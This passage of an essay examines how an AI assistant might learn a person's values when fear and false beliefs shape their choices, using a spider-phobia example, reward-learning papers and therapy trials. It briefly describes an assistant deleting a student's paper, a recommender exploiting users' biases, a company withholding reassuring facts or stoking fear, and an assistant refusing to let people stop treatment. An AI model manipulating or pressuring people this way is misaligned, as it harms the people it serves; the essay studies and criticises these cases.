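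Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that a common method of learning rewards produces the confusion. The method assumes that people compare short episodes only by what happens in them. If people also consider where each episode leads, and each episode lasts a single step, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself.

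Staying out of the storeroom is a means in this sense, because the person does it to avoid a bite or the fear of one. Suppose an assistant records staying out as a goal worth 25, and then the spiders leave. A visit is now worth +10 to the person, but the assistant still values it at −15. It would keep borrowing the neighbour's drill, and would rate a jammed storeroom door as an improvement.

An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If the person began visiting the storeroom to get used to the spiders, the assistant might conclude that they enjoyed being around them and arrange for more.

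The theorem about slight confusion covers only this small example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general. The example also assumes that people are right about where each state leads. A person with a phobia may be wrong about this, and the assistant would then preserve a false belief about spiders as one of the person's values.

### Comparing visits that are already over

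One way to keep beliefs out of the recorded goals is to ask people about episodes whose outcome they can see. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model how someone compares two records of what happened over a limited time. The person gives each record a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The rewards $r$ cover what happens in the record, and $V$ is the person's own estimate of how things will go from its last state onwards, though that estimate can be badly wrong. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people compare records by imagining how each would continue, and that a reward function can represent their preferences about the long run. They prove that under these assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ fit all of the comparisons, then $r$ represents those preferences correctly, so the false beliefs end up in $V$.

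A test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both records in a comparison ended in the same square, because $V$ then cancels out.

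For the storeroom, the observer could describe two afternoons that both end with the person in their kitchen, unbitten. On the first, they went into the storeroom without knowing what would happen, saw a spider and came out with the drill. On the second, they stayed at home without the drill. The harm term drops out because neither afternoon includes a bite, so the two differ only in the drill and the fear.

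If danger is the whole explanation, the person will prefer the storeroom afternoon 88% of the time. This falls to 27% with belief-driven or cue-driven distress of 15, and to about 5% if distress is the whole explanation. So this comparison could separate danger from belief-driven distress, which the person's ordinary choices can't do.

Whether the split can be trusted depends on the person answering the intended question. They may give little weight to a fear that turned out to be groundless, although they would have felt it all afternoon. They may also judge how sensible it was to go in, instead of how the afternoon went. Marklund and Van Roy compare three learning models and show that none reliably recovers the right reward if people score each action by how good a decision it seemed under their false beliefs.

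Their model also assumes that rewards depend on states the observer can see. To account for fear, the observer would have to include it in the description of the state and know how much of it to include.

### Learning the mistakes from data

All these methods require someone to assume in advance what kind of mistakes people make, and a wrong assumption can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who blamed short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoyed writing late into the night. An AI system trying to help could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

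Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn how people get from rewards to actions, including their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah's team tried two. In one version, the network first learned from tasks where the researchers knew the rewards. In the other, the researchers started with a network that modeled people as nearly perfect planners and adjusted it from there.

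They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated agent, including short-sighted ones and ones that over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choices | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards first | 90% |
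| Network that starts from nearly perfect planning | 86% |
| Network that learns everything at once with no such start | 3% |

So learning the mistakes worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the networks could only plan approximately. When the agent did choose perfectly, an exact planning method scored 98.1%, while the networks that learned scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning hurt performance more than the flexibility helped, and recommended combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

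The simulated agent closest to a person with a phobia was the one that exaggerated the risk of slipping into a bad square. Exact planning scored 98.9% on this agent even though it didn't allow for the agent's false belief. This was probably because the agent still reached the best square by a longer route, which showed where the reward was. Someone who hardly ever enters the storeroom gives the observer much less evidence. The tests also used only simulated agents, none of which felt anything like fear.

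Later researchers have continued both approaches. Schwarzer and colleagues learn from examples, and Marklund and Van Roy model beliefs explicitly. Skalse and Abate's theorems are a reason for caution with both, because any remaining error in the model of the person can still lead to the wrong reward.

### A checking procedure

An observer who has divided the 25 can check the result in four steps:

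1. **Vary the assumptions.** Repeat the calculation with other starting probabilities, sensitivities and costs of a bite. If the person puts the chance of harm at 0.10, a visit is bad for them as long as a bite costs less than about 150. At a cost of 200, the same choices would make a visit worth +4.8. An observer who can't rule out 200 doesn't yet know whether a visit would help.
2. **Predict what the person will do after their belief changes.** Write down each explanation's prediction before giving them any news. If they believe the news but don't behave as predicted, change the split before offering more facts. Check the real danger separately, using other people's visits.
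3. **Compare predicted with reported distress.** Use a belief that played no part in fitting the model. If the person now puts the chance of harm at 0.04, belief-driven distress should have fallen from 15 to 6. Cue-driven distress should still be 15, and the danger-only explanation predicts none.
4. **Keep ties open.** Suppose "danger only" and "belief-driven distress" are still equally likely, and the person still believes the chance of harm is 0.10. A visit is then worth either +9.75 or −5.1. The average is +2.3, which seems to favour sending them in, but there is an even chance that doing so would leave them worse off. The observer should keep both figures and ask how frightened the person is before anyone reassures them.

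## Deciding how to help

An assistant often has to act before it knows how the 25 divides. Suppose that after asking, betting and watching, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to danger only, 0.3 to belief-driven distress, 0.4 to cue-driven distress and 0.2 to distress only. The person needs a drill from the storeroom this afternoon. The assistant could press them to go in, tell them the truth about the spiders and let them choose, or fetch the drill for them. It could also offer treatment, which takes longer and makes sense only if they will need the storeroom again.

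### One visit

Pressing means getting the person through the door today, as frightened as they are. Using the true chance of harm and the fear they would actually feel, the average value is:

$$0.1(9.75) + 0.3(-5.1) + 0.4(-5.1) + 0.2(-15) \approx -5.6$$

Telling them the truth works better because it changes who goes in. If they believe it, they go in 87.5% of the time under the first two explanations, where a visit is now worth 9.75. Under the other two, they mostly stay out, which is usually the right choice. The average is +2.7.

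Running the errand costs 3 in time and trouble, so it is worth 10 − 3 = 7 whatever the explanation.

| Action | Danger only | Belief-driven distress | Cue-driven distress | Distress only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Press them to go in | +9.75 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −15 | −5.6 |
| Inform them and let them choose | +8.5 | +8.5 | −1.4 | −0.7 | +2.7 |
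| Run the errand | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |

For a single visit, the errand is clearly the best of these options. If the other explanations keep the same relative proportions, pressing beats the errand only when the probability of "danger only" is above about 84%. Informing beats the errand only when the first two explanations have a combined probability of at least about 84%.

The assistant can also combine two of the actions by telling the person the truth and then offering to fetch the drill if they would still rather not go in. The assistant can't tell which option is better for the person, so it leaves the choice to them. If they choose the better one, the combined action is worth 9.75 with probability 0.4 and 7 with probability 0.6, or 8.1 on average.

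Some errands can't be delegated, of course. Nobody can have a blood test for someone who is afraid of needles.

### When the visits repeat

The errand costs 3 every time, while a successful treatment pays off on every later visit. Suppose treatment causes distress worth 40 in total and has a 0.8 chance of raising each visit to 9.75. (Both numbers are invented.) If it fails, the assistant goes back to running errands. Over $N$ visits, treatment is better when:

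$$N(0.8 \times 9.75 + 0.2 \times 7) - 40 > 7N$$

Treatment gains 2.2 on errands with each visit, so it is the better option from the 19th visit onward. Someone who needs the storeroom every week would be better off within five months, but someone who only needs a drill twice a year would have to wait more than nine years for treatment to be worthwhile.

The assistant should still tell the person the truth first, because if the news is enough, treatment would put them through 40 for nothing.

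The answer is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Treatment overtakes from visit |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| The chance of success is 0.5 | 30 |
| The chance of success is 0.25 | 59 |
| 45% drop out halfway, with half the distress and no benefit | 26 |
| An errand costs 5 | 11 |
| Nobody runs errands, and the person just stays out | 6 |

All of these leave out benefits elsewhere. Someone who lost their fear of spiders could also use the cellar and might sleep better on holiday, so the true break-even point is probably earlier.

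The person's own forecast matters too, because people tend to overpredict their fear. If they expect treatment to cause a distress of 60 instead of 40, it will seem worthwhile only for 28 or more visits. Someone who expected to need the storeroom 25 times would then turn down a treatment that would have benefited them.

### How often treatment works

The standard treatment for phobias is *exposure therapy*, in which people face what they fear, usually in steps and with a therapist's help. *Treatment of specific phobia in adults*, an older review, found that most phobias respond well to exposure in real life, but that many patients refuse it or drop out. More recently, *Assessing spider fear* puts the drop-out rate at up to 45% and describes relapses as common. Fewer than 8% of people with specific phobias seek treatment, according to *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual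 Therapist Character Types*.

Virtual reality might make treatment easier to accept. In *Examining the comparative effectiveness of virtual reality and in-vivo exposure therapy*, Kuleli, Tyson and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which 27% of people refused real-life exposure and 3% refused virtual exposure. They also pooled eight trials with 480 participants and found similar benefits. Compared with control groups, symptoms fell by 0.79 standard deviations with virtual exposure and 0.85 with real-life exposure. Only one of the eight trials concerned spiders, and half were about social anxiety.

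Two reviews from March 2026 broadly agree that virtual exposure helps people with phobias. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar, 2026) reviewed 41 trials and concluded that virtual exposure was generally as effective as real exposure for specific phobias. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 trials and measured two outcomes that are separate in the storeroom case. Phobia symptoms fell by 0.98 standard deviations, and people's willingness to approach what they feared rose by 0.62, though the second figure is much less certain (95% interval 0.11 to 1.12). An assistant would want both improvements, since a person who goes into the storeroom more often but suffers just as much hasn't gained anything.

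Freeman, Haselton and colleagues (2018) ran the trial that best fits the idea of an automated assistant, reported in *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality*. They recruited 100 adults in Oxfordshire who had feared heights for 30 years on average, and randomly assigned 49 to a virtual-reality programme and 51 to usual care, which in practice meant no treatment. An animated coach, the one Elsey quoted on why people fear heights, led participants around a virtual ten-storey building and set them tasks such as rescuing a cat from a tree. The coach asked what they thought would happen to them and had them test that prediction without defences such as holding on to something. Participants chose which of the lower floors to start on and could repeat a task before moving up. They spent about two hours in virtual reality over two weeks.

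Forty-four of the 49 finished the programme, and two stopped because they found it too difficult. Two weeks after the programme ended, 38 of the 49 had at least halved their score on a fear-of-heights questionnaire, compared with none of the control group.

Those 38 people are 78% of the treatment group, which is close to the invented 0.8, but halving a fear may not be enough. If the storeroom person's distress fell from 15 to 7.5, a visit would be worth 10 − 0.1 − 7.5 = +2.4. An errand is worth 7, so they should still send the assistant. For a visit to be worth more than an errand, their distress has to fall below 2.9, a drop of about 81%. In the trial, 25 of the 49 people treated improved by 75% or more. If questionnaire scores track distress, 0.5 is therefore a better estimate of the chance of success than 0.8, and treatment overtakes errands from the 30th visit.

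The main questionnaire also does not separate expected harm from distress, because people rated fears such as falling or fainting while imagining themselves on a ladder or a high balcony. A second questionnaire measured anxiety and avoidance separately. Both fell by almost two thirds in the treatment group, which suggests that the programme did more than correct beliefs. However, nobody tested the participants at a real height, and the last assessment came only four weeks after the first. The company that owns the programme helped to fund and design the trial.

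Researchers have since tried similar treatments in other settings. Bentz, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app to reduce fear*, tested whether a phone app reduced fear of heights in real life. Donker, Fehribach and colleagues (2023), in *Automated mobile virtual reality cognitive behavior therapy for aviophobia*, ran a trial with people afraid of flying. A randomised trial in Iran, *Effect of virtual reality (VR) technology on anxiety control and acrophobia reduction*, also found that virtual reality reduced fear of heights.

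Ghorayeb and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of an automated programme for spider phobia that took a single three-hour session. People worked through eight levels of virtual spiders at their own pace, with points and puzzles, and did about as well as people who spent a session with a therapist and real spiders. *Is Continued Improvement After Automated Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Spider Phobia*, a follow-up of the virtual group, reports that 49 of its 50 members completed the session. Afterwards they got written instructions for practising with real spiders. Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) found in *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)* that one session worked as well for children as a longer course. Shorter treatment might well mean less distress than the invented 40, although three hours with spiders could still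 be very distressing.

Other results are less encouraging. *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia* estimates that about one user in four improved substantially, and the researchers had lost contact with 43% of the app group by the follow-up. Panic disorder differs from a spider phobia, but a 0.25 chance of success would move the break-even point to the 59th visit. Virtual reality may also reduce drop-out less than it reduces refusal. *Virtual Reality Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder* cites trials in which patients were no less likely to drop out of virtual exposure than of real exposure.

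Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who wanted help. Freeman and colleagues' participants answered a radio advertisement. Their results are weak evidence of what would happen to someone whose assistant had talked them into accepting help, and even weaker evidence of what would happen to someone pushed through a storeroom door.

### Relatives who help people avoid things

Families have long run this kind of errand. Psychologists call it *family accommodation*, which means changing one's own behaviour to keep a relative from feeling anxious. It includes doing tasks for the relative, rearranging the household and repeatedly assuring them that nothing bad will happen.

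Family accommodation is extremely common. *How family accommodation impacts anxiety and OCD treatment across the lifespan* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Jacqueline Sperling and colleagues of 131 adults and 67 young people in intensive treatment for anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Patients or their relatives reported some accommodation in 95% of the adult cases and all of the youth cases. In *Assessing Symptom Accommodation of Social Anxiety Symptoms Among Chinese Adults*, 75.5% of the adults whose families accommodated their social anxiety said relatives helped them avoid things.

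The usual worry is that accommodating a fear keeps it going, as avoidance can. *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* attributes this to negative reinforcement, in which avoiding something brings relief, so the child avoids it again. In *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, Dunning, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue on similar grounds that therapists can prolong young people's anxiety by supporting avoidance, though they acknowledge that this rests more on theory than on data. In one review of 132 psychotherapy trials, only 28 had systematically assessed harm of any kind.

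The existing data are mixed. In Sperling's study, patients whose families accommodated them more were more severely ill when they arrived. *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, which pooled 108 studies, found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.42. But families also help more when anxiety is severe, so the correlation doesn't show that the help made anyone worse. In both papers, the amount of accommodation at the start didn't predict how much patients improved in treatment. Sperling's patients were in programmes that taught relatives to cut back, so her result doesn't show that accommodation is harmless when nobody addresses it.

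In the storeroom, an errand probably does little harm by preventing a visit, since the person hardly ever goes in anyway. The larger effect is that errands weaken the incentive to get treatment. Treatment is worthwhile from the 6th visit without errands, but only from the 19th with them, because they make life with the phobia fairly comfortable. Putting off treatment may be reasonable by the person's own values, as long as the errands continue. If the assistant breaks down or the family moves away, the person goes back to staying out and is still afraid.

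So errands make the most sense as a stopgap, or as a permanent arrangement for things that rarely come up. The families in Sperling's study reduced their help gradually. Parents who had been walking an anxious child into school, for example, spent a little less time on it as treatment went on. If the person agrees, an assistant could do something similar, first fetching the drill while they stand at the open door, and later going in with them.

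Giving information can also become accommodation. It is useful to tell someone once that only one visit in a thousand ends in harm, but repeating it before every visit because they ask is the kind of reassurance these programmes try to reduce.

### Whose judgement decides

So far the assistant has chosen for the person by adding up values. The person may also have views about the fear itself, which don't fit easily into the sum. Many people with phobias wish they weren't afraid. Philosophers and AI researchers call a wish like this a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or about how one makes decisions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of wishing to have one's unconscious fears removed.

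Armstrong had earlier proposed, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, that an AI system should learn such wishes explicitly. It would start with the preferences that a person's choices reveal, then look for *unendorsed factors*, which are influences on those choices that the person would rather not have. His examples include prejudice and bias from worry. The model treats what choices reveal as a mixture of preference and bias. Only the person's meta-preferences determine which is which, so something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, agrees that it is one.

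This is an attractive answer to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it takes the missing assumptions from the person instead of from a programmer. It also protects people with unusual tastes. If someone avoids spiders and is content to do so, the assistant should not treat that as an error.

If applied carelessly, though, it would repeat one of the mistakes this subject began with. Suppose the person says they wish spiders didn't frighten them. The assistant marks the fear as an unendorsed factor, deletes the 15 from the calculation and concludes that a visit is worth 9.9. But the person will still be terrified in the storeroom. Their wish is a reason to offer treatment, not to press them to visit.

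The wish also doesn't settle how much treatment the person should put up with. Armstrong's simple version gives higher-order preferences priority over all lower ones, because he had no good way to weigh them against each other. Taken literally, that would justify distress of 4,000 to cure a fear that affects only a few trips to the neighbour's house. He does allow a still higher-level preference to overrule the wish. His example is someone who wants to procrastinate less, but not if they would lose their imagination. The person in the storeroom might similarly want to lose their fear but not want anyone to push them into it.

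If they refuse treatment, the refusal may itself come from fear and an exaggerated idea of what treatment involves, so the assistant has reason to correct that idea. It could mention that most people in the Oxfordshire trial finished, that it took them about two hours, and that they chose where to start. It could also suggest something smaller, such as looking at a photograph. But if an adult understands the choice and still says no, that decision should stand. The assistant's case for treatment depends on a success rate it can't know for this person and a guess about how many drills they will need. The calculation also leaves out how bad it is to be overruled in one's own home.

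A harder case is someone who agrees to treatment but wants to stop halfway. Dunning and colleagues argue that ending an exercise early because a child is distressed can confirm the child's belief that the situation is dangerous. But an assistant that won't let people stop is pressuring them, even if they agreed to the treatment earlier. It would help if the person decided beforehand, while calm, how much encouragement they want and chose a word that ends the session without argument.

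Armstrong suggests learning preferences from data that the AI system can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. Otherwise the system could shape the preferences it is supposed to learn, even through its choice of questions. For example, someone who fears spiders will answer "Would you like to be free of this irrational fear?" differently from "Would you like to spend three hours with spiders?"

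The storeroom assistant has this problem as soon as it starts running errands. Someone who can have the drill brought to them has less reason to go into the storeroom, and the assistant might mistake their fewer visits for growing fear. Records from before the errands began avoid this problem, but they go out of date, particularly if treatment works.

### What else the assistant could do with its knowledge

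An assistant that has worked all this out knows what frightens the person, how badly they misjudge the danger and what would calm them. Gorman and Armstrong warn that such knowledge is dangerous in a system with the wrong goal. They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day, and whose goal is to get the user to watch to the end. The chance of that is:

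$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

Here $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and what the user really enjoys. $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on this user. A small value of either keeps the user watching, but only a small $\Delta_R$ benefits them. A video is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, compared with whatever else they would have been doing.

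When the service had full information about 150 simulated users, it got them to finish about 77% of the videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3 a day. A service that started with information only about people's irrationalities exploited them as far as it could from the first day. One that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm, although the harm increased as it learned which tricks worked.

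The simulation builds in much of its conclusion, because the tricks are worthless to users by definition, but it still describes some businesses fairly well. Suppose a company charges for each errand. A person who would otherwise certainly stay out of the storeroom will pay up to 10 to have the drill fetched. If their fear rests on a false belief and they learn the truth, going in themselves is worth 9.75 to them, so they will pay at most 0.25 for the errand. Telling the truth would cost the company nearly all of its income from this customer. The company could avoid that loss without lying, by keeping quiet about the expert's report or occasionally sending a photograph of a large spider.

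Whoever runs the assistant shouldn't earn more when the person it helps stays afraid, and shouldn't judge the assistant by how many errands it runs. The assistant should never try to raise the person's fear or their estimate of the danger above what the facts support, even to get them into treatment. The person should be able to read, correct and delete the assistant's record of their fears, and no one with something to sell should have access to it.

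Gorman and Armstrong go further, and recommend that AI systems learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then working out their values from behaviour. This challenges the methods this subject relies on, which infer false beliefs in order to learn values. In the storeroom case, however, an assistant can help without knowing whether the person has a false belief. It can pass on the expert's report, which does no harm to someone who already knows that the spiders are harmless, then offer to fetch the drill and mention that treatment exists. This combination is worth 8.1 for a single visit, and it doesn't require estimating how the person's 25 divides.
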